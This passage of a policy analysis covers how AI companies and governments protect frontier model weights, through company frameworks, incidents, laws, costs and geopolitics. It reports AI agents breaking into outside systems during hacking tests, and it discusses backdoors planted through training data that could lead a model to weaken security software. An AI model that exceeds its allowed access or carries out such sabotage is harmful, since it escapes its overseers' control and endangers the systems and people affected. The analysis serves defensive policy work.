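| Anthropic, October 2026 (list of attackers from May 2025) | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, untargeted state hacking | States that target it specifically; staff who can get access to systems that process the weights | Models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research |
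| OpenAI, September 2026 | Names none | Names none | "Critical" abilities, which GPT-6 Astra has reached in hacking |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Gives no present level; wants models open to dangerous misuse protected against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | States, for those models | Full automation of AI research (September 2025 version) |
| Meta, February 2025 | Names none | Names none | "High" or "critical" risk, which would limit access to a small group |
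| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | States, by implication | Specifies no higher level |
| DeepSeek | Not among METR's twelve | | |

The entries describe different things. Anthropic and xAI say which attackers they can stop today, while Google DeepMind says how well a model should be protected once it reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI and Meta list security measures without saying which attackers those measures should stop. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a thief could gain only its unreleased models and unpublished methods.

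### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic adopted its current standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 blocks dangerous answers and also protects the model's weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without those blocks.

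In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also sets traps for intruders, and in October 2024 it planned to include files of fake weights among them. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need.

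The standard does not cover two kinds of outside attacker. One is a state programme that targets Anthropic specifically, for instance by recruiting an employee or devising a new method of attack. The other is a non-state organisation with the resources of a state, of which there are roughly ten.

The standard also doesn't cover theft by some of Anthropic's own staff. At first it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, shortly before ASL-3 took effect, the company widened the exclusion to anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards by tricking it than by stealing it. That argument is reasonable for weapons, the danger ASL-3 addressed, but poor for espionage, because a foreign service needs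 only one such employee.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises less protection against insiders than RAND expects of SL3, despite the matching number. RAND expects SL3 to thwart an insider with real access, whereas Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 would stop someone like Linwei Ding if his job had included access to the weights. Anthropic would still have some defence, because the two-person rule would get in his way. ASL-3 also covers only weights. Anthropic says it protects its research methods too, but it has set no comparable public standard for them.

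### What changed in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of others and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list if other companies do not.

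Anthropic now recommends that the AI industry protect two kinds of model against capable states, with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The first kind could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. The second kind could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. For these, Anthropic plans to finish research projects on extreme security, record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for spies and intruders.

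Aschenbrenner worries most about the second model, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027. He would protect it at the level RAND calls SL5. Anthropic recommends SL4, one level lower, and does not promise to reach even that by itself. Its recommendation is also hard to reconcile with its stated aim that stealing the weights should not help even attackers backed by "top-tier states", because SL4 is not meant to stop such states' top-priority operations.

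Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states was not yet possible. A promise that Anthropic could not keep would have been worth little, but under the old policy, missing the standard was supposed to stop the work. The company calls its new security targets public goals rather than "hard commitments". It still promises to delay a model that automates AI research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

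The largest new goal is to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this work because it is building more of its own.

A second project tested what research would be like under extreme security, including isolated networks. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026, but Anthropic postponed it to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure lost productivity, and begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

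Anthropic made quick progress in five months, but it had put little effort into the matching physical security and did not publish how much productivity it lost. The prototypes are therefore evidence that some of the company's work can run in isolation, but they provide little evidence about whether a state could break in.

Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It could detect sabotage in which an intruder alters or replaces a finished model. It would not detect a backdoor planted through training data, because the weights the company approved would already contain it.

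### Google DeepMind since 2024

Aschenbrenner based his claim that Google DeepMind was at the lowest security level on the first version of the company's framework, published in May 2024. The framework had levels from 0 to 4, with level 0 representing ordinary industry practice, and he took this as an admission. That was a fair reading, but ordinary practice at Google may be better than at a start-up. Thiergart said in May 2025 that most people regarded Google as one of the leaders in security, and then cited the Ding case as a reason for concern.

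In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) began to recommend a security level for each dangerous ability. Under the next version of its framework, a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI would need Security Level 4, the highest level, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In April 2026 the company raised the level for models open to dangerous misuse to "2+". The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It also criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

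Google DeepMind has become much more specific about the security its future models need, but it has not said in these policies which level it has reached. Like Anthropic, it argues that strict security works only if the whole industry adopts it.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to better isolate its training systems, tighten network controls and expand monitoring.

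On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI promised isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

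These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will delay valuable work for security. But OpenAI designed its safeguards around two dangers, malicious customers and a model that acts without permission, and did not list theft of the weights. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. A thief with the weights could remove these refusals, so the promised protection for the weights matters a great deal. OpenAI has not said which attackers that protection should stop.

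On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models access to the internet. In August Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a large transfer, but the figure does not show how many of the engineers protect weights.

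No weights are known to have leaked in these incidents, and companies presumably guard their weights more carefully than a test environment. But super-security depends heavily on isolated networks, and here a network that was supposed to be isolated let models reach the internet. The mistake was also in a partner's system, which a developer cannot inspect as easily as its own.

Smaller accidents give some idea of everyday standards:

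- In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It contained users' conversations and secret keys.
- In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key on a public website for about two months. Anyone who found it could have used private models made for Elon Musk's companies. Three months later xAI said that it could stop a motivated non-state attacker.
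- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public software package.

None of these mistakes exposed a frontier model's weights, and an intelligence service could have exploited them without special skill. They are weak evidence of how well companies protect weights, but better evidence of how well companies protect algorithmic insights, which are spread across the ordinary code, messages and databases where such mistakes happen.

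### What outsiders think, and what they can check

The most direct outside estimate comes from Thiergart, who told a conference in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She said a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies and stressed that none of it was public. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she had unusually good access, but she was also arguing for more work on security. The estimate is nearly a year and a half old, and Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and OpenAI's changes for Astra were either just starting then or came later. Still, a developer that has advanced two levels from SL2 since then would be at SL4, one level below SL5.

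*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a large part of the shortfall does not come from unsolved technical problems.

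The grades cover risk management in general, and information security is only part of that. They also measure what companies have promised in writing, which may not reflect how good their defences are. Stelling and colleagues found that many policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken its word. Some commitments had also become weaker over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date.

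In February, a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

Secrecy about defences is partly justified, since a detailed account would help attackers. Anthropic removes some details from its public security goals for this reason, and shares the full version with its staff, its board and the trust that oversees the company. But outsiders then have to rely on audits, which may not test whether a company could keep out an intelligence service. Anthropic holds several standard security certificates, for example, which are useful evidence of orderly practice but do not test this.

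Under its current policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether they worked. An outside expert must assess the company's risk reports if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees Anthropic asks for a review. A review that the trust requests may stay private. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the complete reports to all regular staff. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Limiting access is sensible for security, but it also means fewer people could notice a false claim.

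A company may not know when its own safeguards fail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not covered some conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of conversations at 133 million. The gap was in the half of ASL-3 that blocks dangerous answers, so it does not show that the weights were exposed. But Anthropic missed a fault in one of its best-known safeguards for eleven months, and outsiders learned of it only because the company disclosed it.

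The same risk report has an appendix on weight security. However, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for hacking ability. A model could therefore become far more valuable to a foreign intelligence service as a hacking tool without automatically triggering stronger protection for its weights.

### What the law requires

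The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. They can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. They must also consider any other attackers they expect, which for a frontier developer could well include foreign states.

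The code lists measures such as encrypting unreleased weights and keeping a register of everywhere they are stored. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It treats the theft of weights as a serious incident, which a company must report within five days of learning about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter containing these measures. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

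The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use the requests to obtain documents that a company would never publish, though the public may not see the answers.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify which attackers companies must defend against or set a minimum level of security. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may reward vague promises, since a company that names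 a strong attacker gives the state a specific commitment to enforce. SB 53 also requires companies to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured, so California might not learn of a theft that the same company had to report in Europe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days. Illinois has also adopted a law on audits of AI developers. An auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised, which outsiders currently cannot. But if the company has promised only to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, it could pass the audit and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

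## Could a private company reach this level on its own?

An unnamed security expert cited in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness estimated that even if a private company made an all-out effort to protect an AGI's weights, China would probably still be able to steal them if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

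This estimate is one person's judgement, reported second-hand and without the reasoning behind it. Readers cannot tell how long the expert expected the private effort to last or how much the company would spend. The estimate also compares only a company working alone with a government project. It leaves out a company that runs its own defences with help from government investigators, spies and guards, which is closer to what several later proposals recommend. The estimate is therefore some evidence of a large gap between private and state protection, but it does not show that only a government project would close it.

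Evidence published since then suggests that a company could build most of super-security itself, but would lack a few things that only a government has. It would also probably lose ground to competitors that did not make the same effort.

### How far apart the experts are

The views of RAND's specialists ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough against any attacker to thinking no defence would be. The SL5 Task Force's position is between these extremes. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

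Both dates are goals rather than forecasts. On its page at the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force says that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research. The six-month timeline depends on the company already having the shielded buildings, the right chips and the vetted staff. The company would therefore have to pay for most of the protection years before knowing whether it would need that protection.

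Some sceptics in online debates about AI risk deny that state-proof security exists, and doubt that anyone could protect a file in constant use from a state operation for even two years. The dispute is partly about definitions. Under one proposed standard, a top-priority operation should fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years. If the risk stays constant, the chance that the weights are stolen within five years is then 23 to 43 per cent. A sceptic could fairly call that a failure, but it might satisfy a developer that needs to protect each model only until a better one replaces it.

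### Money, time, chips and people

The boldest public estimate of what SL5 would cost comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the figure was not well calibrated.

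If he is right, a rival with the same budget and ordinary security would have 1.5 times as much to spend on everything else. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, that advantage equals nearly five months of progress (8 × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 4.7).

IFP has published a plan for a "national AI security sprint" by the team behind RAND's 2024 report. The plan puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. But it does not separate the cost of the security from the cost of the data centres, so it doesn't show how much more a developer would pay for SL5 than for an ordinary site of the same size.

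According to IFP, no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against a leading state's top-priority operations. IFP's plan starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train them, followed by full-scale construction. IFP expects the government to need two to three years of coordinated work, but gives no date for the first full-scale site.

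Ladish cites RAND's estimate that some of the necessary research could take as long as five years. Five years from 2024 is 2029, which is consistent with the task force's target. But developers expect to need the protection sooner. Anthropic considers a model that automates AI research plausible by early 2027, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If these forecasts are right and the target is met, the models could arrive a year or two before the defences.

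Security features have to be part of a chip's design before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory. A developer that buys its chips can only ask the manufacturer for these features, and the manufacturer has to weigh the request against what its other customers want. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, has more control. Extra money can do less to shorten this part of the timetable than any other.

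**Staff.** Nobody has published a survey of how many researchers would leave rather than accept SL5 rules. The best evidence comes from Thiergart, who has dealt with the companies and said in May 2025 that she thought it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier engineers to move to remote data centres. She also said that a very high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens, and that companies could not replace some of them. The normal clearance process would be too slow for the industry in any case.

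Her draft standard addresses the first problem by allowing secure offices in cities. The second could worsen if the government imposed its own rules. In 2026 the Trump administration decided, on the advice of national security officials, to block foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. If a developer had to apply such a rule inside its own laboratories, it could lose some of the people who understand its models best.

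**Research speed.** Aschenbrenner's figure of a 10 per cent research slowdown is only illustrative, and Anthropic has not published its measurements from its isolated prototypes. Thiergart expects compartmentalisation like that usual in secret US programmes to reduce the industry's productivity by a "prohibitive" amount, but gives no figure. A company with a lead of several months could bear a 10 per cent slowdown for a while, but a 30 per cent slowdown would set it back more than three and a half months a year and could use up the same lead in one or two years.

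Aschenbrenner also argues that starting early would reduce the total loss, because he expects the US government to demand a crackdown eventually and thinks a company would suffer much more if it had to introduce every measure at once. That is plausible, because a company that tries the rules on a few teams can find out which ones make work impossible. But early measures slow research during years when the company's models may not yet be worth a state's full effort.

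### Why no company wants to go first

A company that protects its models pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and the country $100 billion, and that a $3 billion security programme would make the theft 20 percentage points less likely. On average, the programme would save the country $20 billion but the company only $2 billion, which is less than the company paid for it. IFP gives a realistic example of the same problem. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime.

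Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down alone may also lose researchers to a rival with looser rules. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5.

One careful company also does little for national security if its competitors have equally good models. The table covers five companies with equally good models, assuming that a foreign service tries to steal from all of them and that its chances of success are independent. It represents the unnamed expert's "likely" as a 60 per cent risk and single digits as 9 per cent.

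| Risk of theft at each developer | Chance that at least one loses its weights |
|---|---|
| 60% at all five | 99% |
| 9% at one, 60% at four | 98% |
| 9% at four, 60% at one | 73% |
| 9% at all five | 38% |
| 9% at a single project, with no other developers | 9% |

Each company's investment changes the result more than the previous one's, from hardly at all for the first to a great deal for the last. Even if every company reduced its own risk to single digits, the country would still face a substantial risk. Ladish uses the same reasoning to argue for fewer, more centralised projects, though whether that would be desirable is a separate question. The table exaggerates the problem if one company is far ahead, because a thief would gain much less by stealing from the others.

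Common standards would help if every leading developer followed them, since none would then lose customers or staff to a less careful American rival. Six developers already work together on security through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that described its role to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*. But members can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive, and a company that has fallen behind is the most tempted to do so.

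A subsidy would address the cost more directly. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. These could be valuable rewards for a company short of electricity, and the government would not have to pay for the security itself. IFP goes further, proposing that the government own the SL5 facilities and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

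Regulation would bind the companies that refuse to cooperate. In a separate report on governing AI security, RAND warns that very strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out of the market and make American companies less competitive. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small firms. But it would not bind developers in other countries, so the slowdown would still reduce the United States' lead over them.

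### What only a government can supply

Besides deeper vetting and the threat of prison for leaks, a government can give a company information about its attackers that the company can't get for itself. IFP proposes that the intelligence agencies collect information on threats to AI systems, warn developers about them, and speed up clearances for the employees who need to read the warnings.

Ladish thinks the government is also needed to test the defences. Companies normally hire specialists to try to break into their systems, but the best state hackers are more skilled and can do things that are illegal for anyone else, such as planting a spy or attacking a supplier. A company that had never faced such an attack would not know whether it had reached SL5. IFP proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack the most important AI systems every three months, using zero-days,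 physical break-ins and real employees' credentials.

Private companies can hire armed guards, as operators of American nuclear power stations do. IFP also cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for giving private employers special legal powers to vet their staff. However, the commission's rules do not require operators to design their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, because national defence is the government's job. AI companies could follow the same model, protecting their sites against ordinary threats under federal rules and relying on the state for the rest.

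### Governments lose secrets too

Government protection does not guarantee security. Ladish's main example is the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. China stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using them to reach others. The American government had strong reasons to protect the plans, but it depended on companies whose security it did not fully control. An AI project would also depend on such companies.

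In 2016 a CIA employee, Joshua Schulte, copied the agency's secret hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017. An internal CIA report, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, roughly the scale of a frontier model's files. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it. The CIA used security clearances, lie-detector tests and an isolated network, but had poor internal controls on that network. A hardware limit on outgoing data might have done more to prevent the theft than another background check.

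Known failures are weak evidence of how often governments succeed, because the secrets they keep successfully are not made public. The failures do show that handing a model to the government would not by itself bring the risk below 10 percent. Ladish thinks technology companies employ many of the best defensive engineers, understand AI systems better than government agencies do, and can pay more. He therefore favours a partnership between companies and government, although he admits he has no clear plan for one.

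### How far Washington has got

Congress passed two relevant measures in the defence law of December 2025. One gave the NSA much the same task as a bill proposed that June, under which the agency would write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting AI from foreign states. The bill had supporters from both parties, according to FedScoop. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

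*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the NSA to identify weaknesses that a state could use to steal or sabotage advanced AI, determine which parts of the supply chain would help a rival most, and describe how to detect attacks and recover from them. Companies may help voluntarily. The section sets no deadline and does not require developers to follow the guidance. The NSA may also classify the guidance, which would prevent outsiders from judging its quality.

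The other measure could have more force. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, explains that the Defense Department must write standards for the cyber and physical security of the AI it uses, then include them in its contracts. A developer that wants military business would have to comply. How much this helps depends on whether the standards cover the developer's most capable models or only the systems it sells to the military.

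A Senate bill introduced on 29 September 2026 would extend the same approach. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff and protect weights, confirm the information every 90 days, and report an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill would apply to contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The government would learn much more about the companies' defences than it can from their published policies. But the bill would not cover a developer without large military contracts, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced in May.

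The White House has mostly relied on cooperation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended setting technical standards for high-security military and intelligence AI data centres, and working more closely with developers to protect against hackers and insiders. NIST's voluntary draft guidance of July 2026 covers some of the same topics. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

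An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their new models early, and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. A House bill of 10 November would make such reviews compulsory and have the NSA conduct them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The reviewers would look for dangerous abilities, so a model could pass even if its developer guarded it badly. The NSA would also receive information about how companies train their models, which would give foreign spies another place to look for it. Another House bill, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

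Little of this was settled by early December 2026. As of October, the next defence bill had passed the full House but only a committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, legislators were still trying to add tighter export controls on chips to the year-end bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats had meanwhile won both chambers in the midterm elections. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

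None of these measures would pay for the SL5 facilities in IFP's plan or for Gladstone AI's broader proposal, a government-backed project with security designed in from the start. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

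The government may be doing more than it has announced. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with the companies, while members of Congress complained that its strategy was ad hoc. The NSA also works with Anthropic employees, according to The Decoder. Such cooperation could give a developer some of the intelligence and testing it lacks without a new law, but it could not give the company new legal powers over its staff.

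### Could AI make the defences cheaper?

AI could do some of the engineering that makes SL5 so expensive. RAND's benchmark for SL5 strictly limits whose software a developer may use, so the company would have to check or replace much of the outside software it now uses. IFP says a leading developer's code can contain billions of lines. An engineer who carefully reviewed 200 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need about 3,000 years to review one billion. No company could afford to do that by hand, but many copies of a capable model could at least do a first review.

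AI could also help to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Engineers rarely do this for large systems because it takes specialists a long time. IFP wants DARPA to develop proof tools that companies without such specialists could use, and tools that automatically rewrite insecure software. A frontier developer would have an advantage because it can use its newest model on its own defences before anyone outside has access to it.

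There are good reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Software that a company writes for itself has few users, so flaws that outsiders would notice in a popular program may stay hidden. IFP expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve changes to important systems before making them. Attackers also do not have to wait for the newest models. Systems that can exploit security flaws are already available as older commercial products, free downloads and black-market copies, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

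A company that lets a model rebuild its defences also has to trust the model. If a foreign service had planted a backdoor in it, the model could add flaws to the software meant to keep that service out. Checking the model's work with a different model, or with mathematical proofs that a simple program can verify, would reduce this danger.

AI would help least with the parts of SL5 that take longest. A model can review code overnight, but it cannot investigate a job applicant's foreign contacts using files the company isn't allowed to see, or add a security feature to chips that have already left the factory. If AI progress speeds up, software defences could improve quickly while buildings, chips and staff vetting remain several years behind.

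## Would super-security make the world safer?

Stronger protection for frontier models would probably make the world safer from terrorists and small states, though most of that benefit doesn't require super-security. Shutting out a rival superpower is much less certain to help. It could give the leading country time to be careful, or convince the rival that only force will stop a project it can't copy or monitor.

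### What a longer lead could buy

Aschenbrenner wants super-security mainly so that a developer can keep a lead long enough to pause for six months and make its systems safe. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, extend the idea to governments. If export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights kept frontier AI in the United States, the US government could, at least for a while, regulate it by domestic law without fearing that the same work would continue elsewhere.

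A lead leaves time for caution, but someone still has to decide to use it that way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that officials in a race may accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative is falling behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton thought three in a million was the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Better security should ease this pressure, because the leader would have less reason to fear that a rival will steal its best model. But it would not stop the leader from using the whole lead to get further ahead.

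The benefit of super-security against terrorists and small states depends less on anyone's restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers can deter each other, but that terrorists are less predictable and far more likely to make biological weapons. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Still, keeping out most of these groups takes roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, or SL4 if AI gives them the hacking skills of a large intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues ask only for protection against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who would release a model on principle.

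Keeping a frontier model from terrorists might still require keeping it from superpowers, because a state that stole the model might fail to secure its copy. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. A month later, according to the American and British governments, North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted English hospitals. If the Chinese state stole a frontier model and then lost control of its copy, the model could spread in the same way.

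### Agreements that others can check

Super-security could also help governments that want to limit AI by treaty. Scher and Thiergart examined how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. A limit on training very large new models can be checked without knowing where existing weights are, because inspectors mainly need to find the AI chips and check how they are being used. But to enforce a limit on how finished models are used, inspectors need to know about every running copy, and they would miss a stolen copy on undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely.

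The same hardware could help with both security and inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The chips can run a model that answers questions in text, but they cannot exchange data with the outside fast enough to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. The SL5 draft uses a similar limit to guard against theft, and inspectors could use one to check that separate sites are not secretly training a model together.

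But inspection also conflicts with secrecy, because a country would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres it had spent billions protecting from foreign agents. Confidential computing might allow two countries to run only code they had both approved, without either seeing the other's data. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that report only whether a site is complying. Neither method can yet withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they describe need years of research.

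They include protecting weights among the work that must start early, which gives supporters of a treaty a good reason to want better security now. But a government that believes its lead is safe may see less need to negotiate.

### Is there a lead to protect?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the estimate also roughly indicates the American lead over China. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a four-month lead would be too short to allow a six-month pause. Super-security also looks hardly worth the effort if rivals will soon have similar models without stealing anything.

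An average across many tests can hide larger gaps in particular skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by British and American government evaluators of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run any code the attacker chose, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

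On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a few months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. By then the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, though the evaluators had switched off their safeguards. Ten attempts measure ability only roughly, but these results suggest that an open model can acquire a dangerous skill within months of a closed one, even if it is less reliable.

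How much super-security would widen the gap depends on why the gap is so small. If Chinese developers keep up by stealing insights, better security would slow them. It would make little difference if they rely on distillation, and none if they rely on their own research and published work.

Distillation, which American agencies allege and China denies, may well explain part of China's progress. But a company cannot learn how to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, from another model's answers. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, could have learned that from its own engineers, published research or stolen insights, and no public case shows that it stole any.

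If, for example, a rival without stolen insights would progress at 75 per cent of the leader's speed, stopping the theft would widen a four-month gap to seven months after one year and ten months after two. If the rival could match the leader's speed without stealing, the gap would stay at four months.

Epoch can compare only models that outsiders are able to test, but a thief might take a model months before its release. A four-month lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up research. At ten times the speed, four months would produce as much progress as 40 months at the old speed. These points are a good reply to the claim that the lead is too short, but they mainly support protecting unreleased models that can automate research, and are a weaker argument for protecting everything a company makes in the same way.

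A lead also matters less if being first brings no lasting advantage. RAND argues that companies or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they withstand the disruption from AI better. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. These arguments, like Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be decisive, are about a situation nobody has seen.

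### Would a rival attack what it cannot steal?

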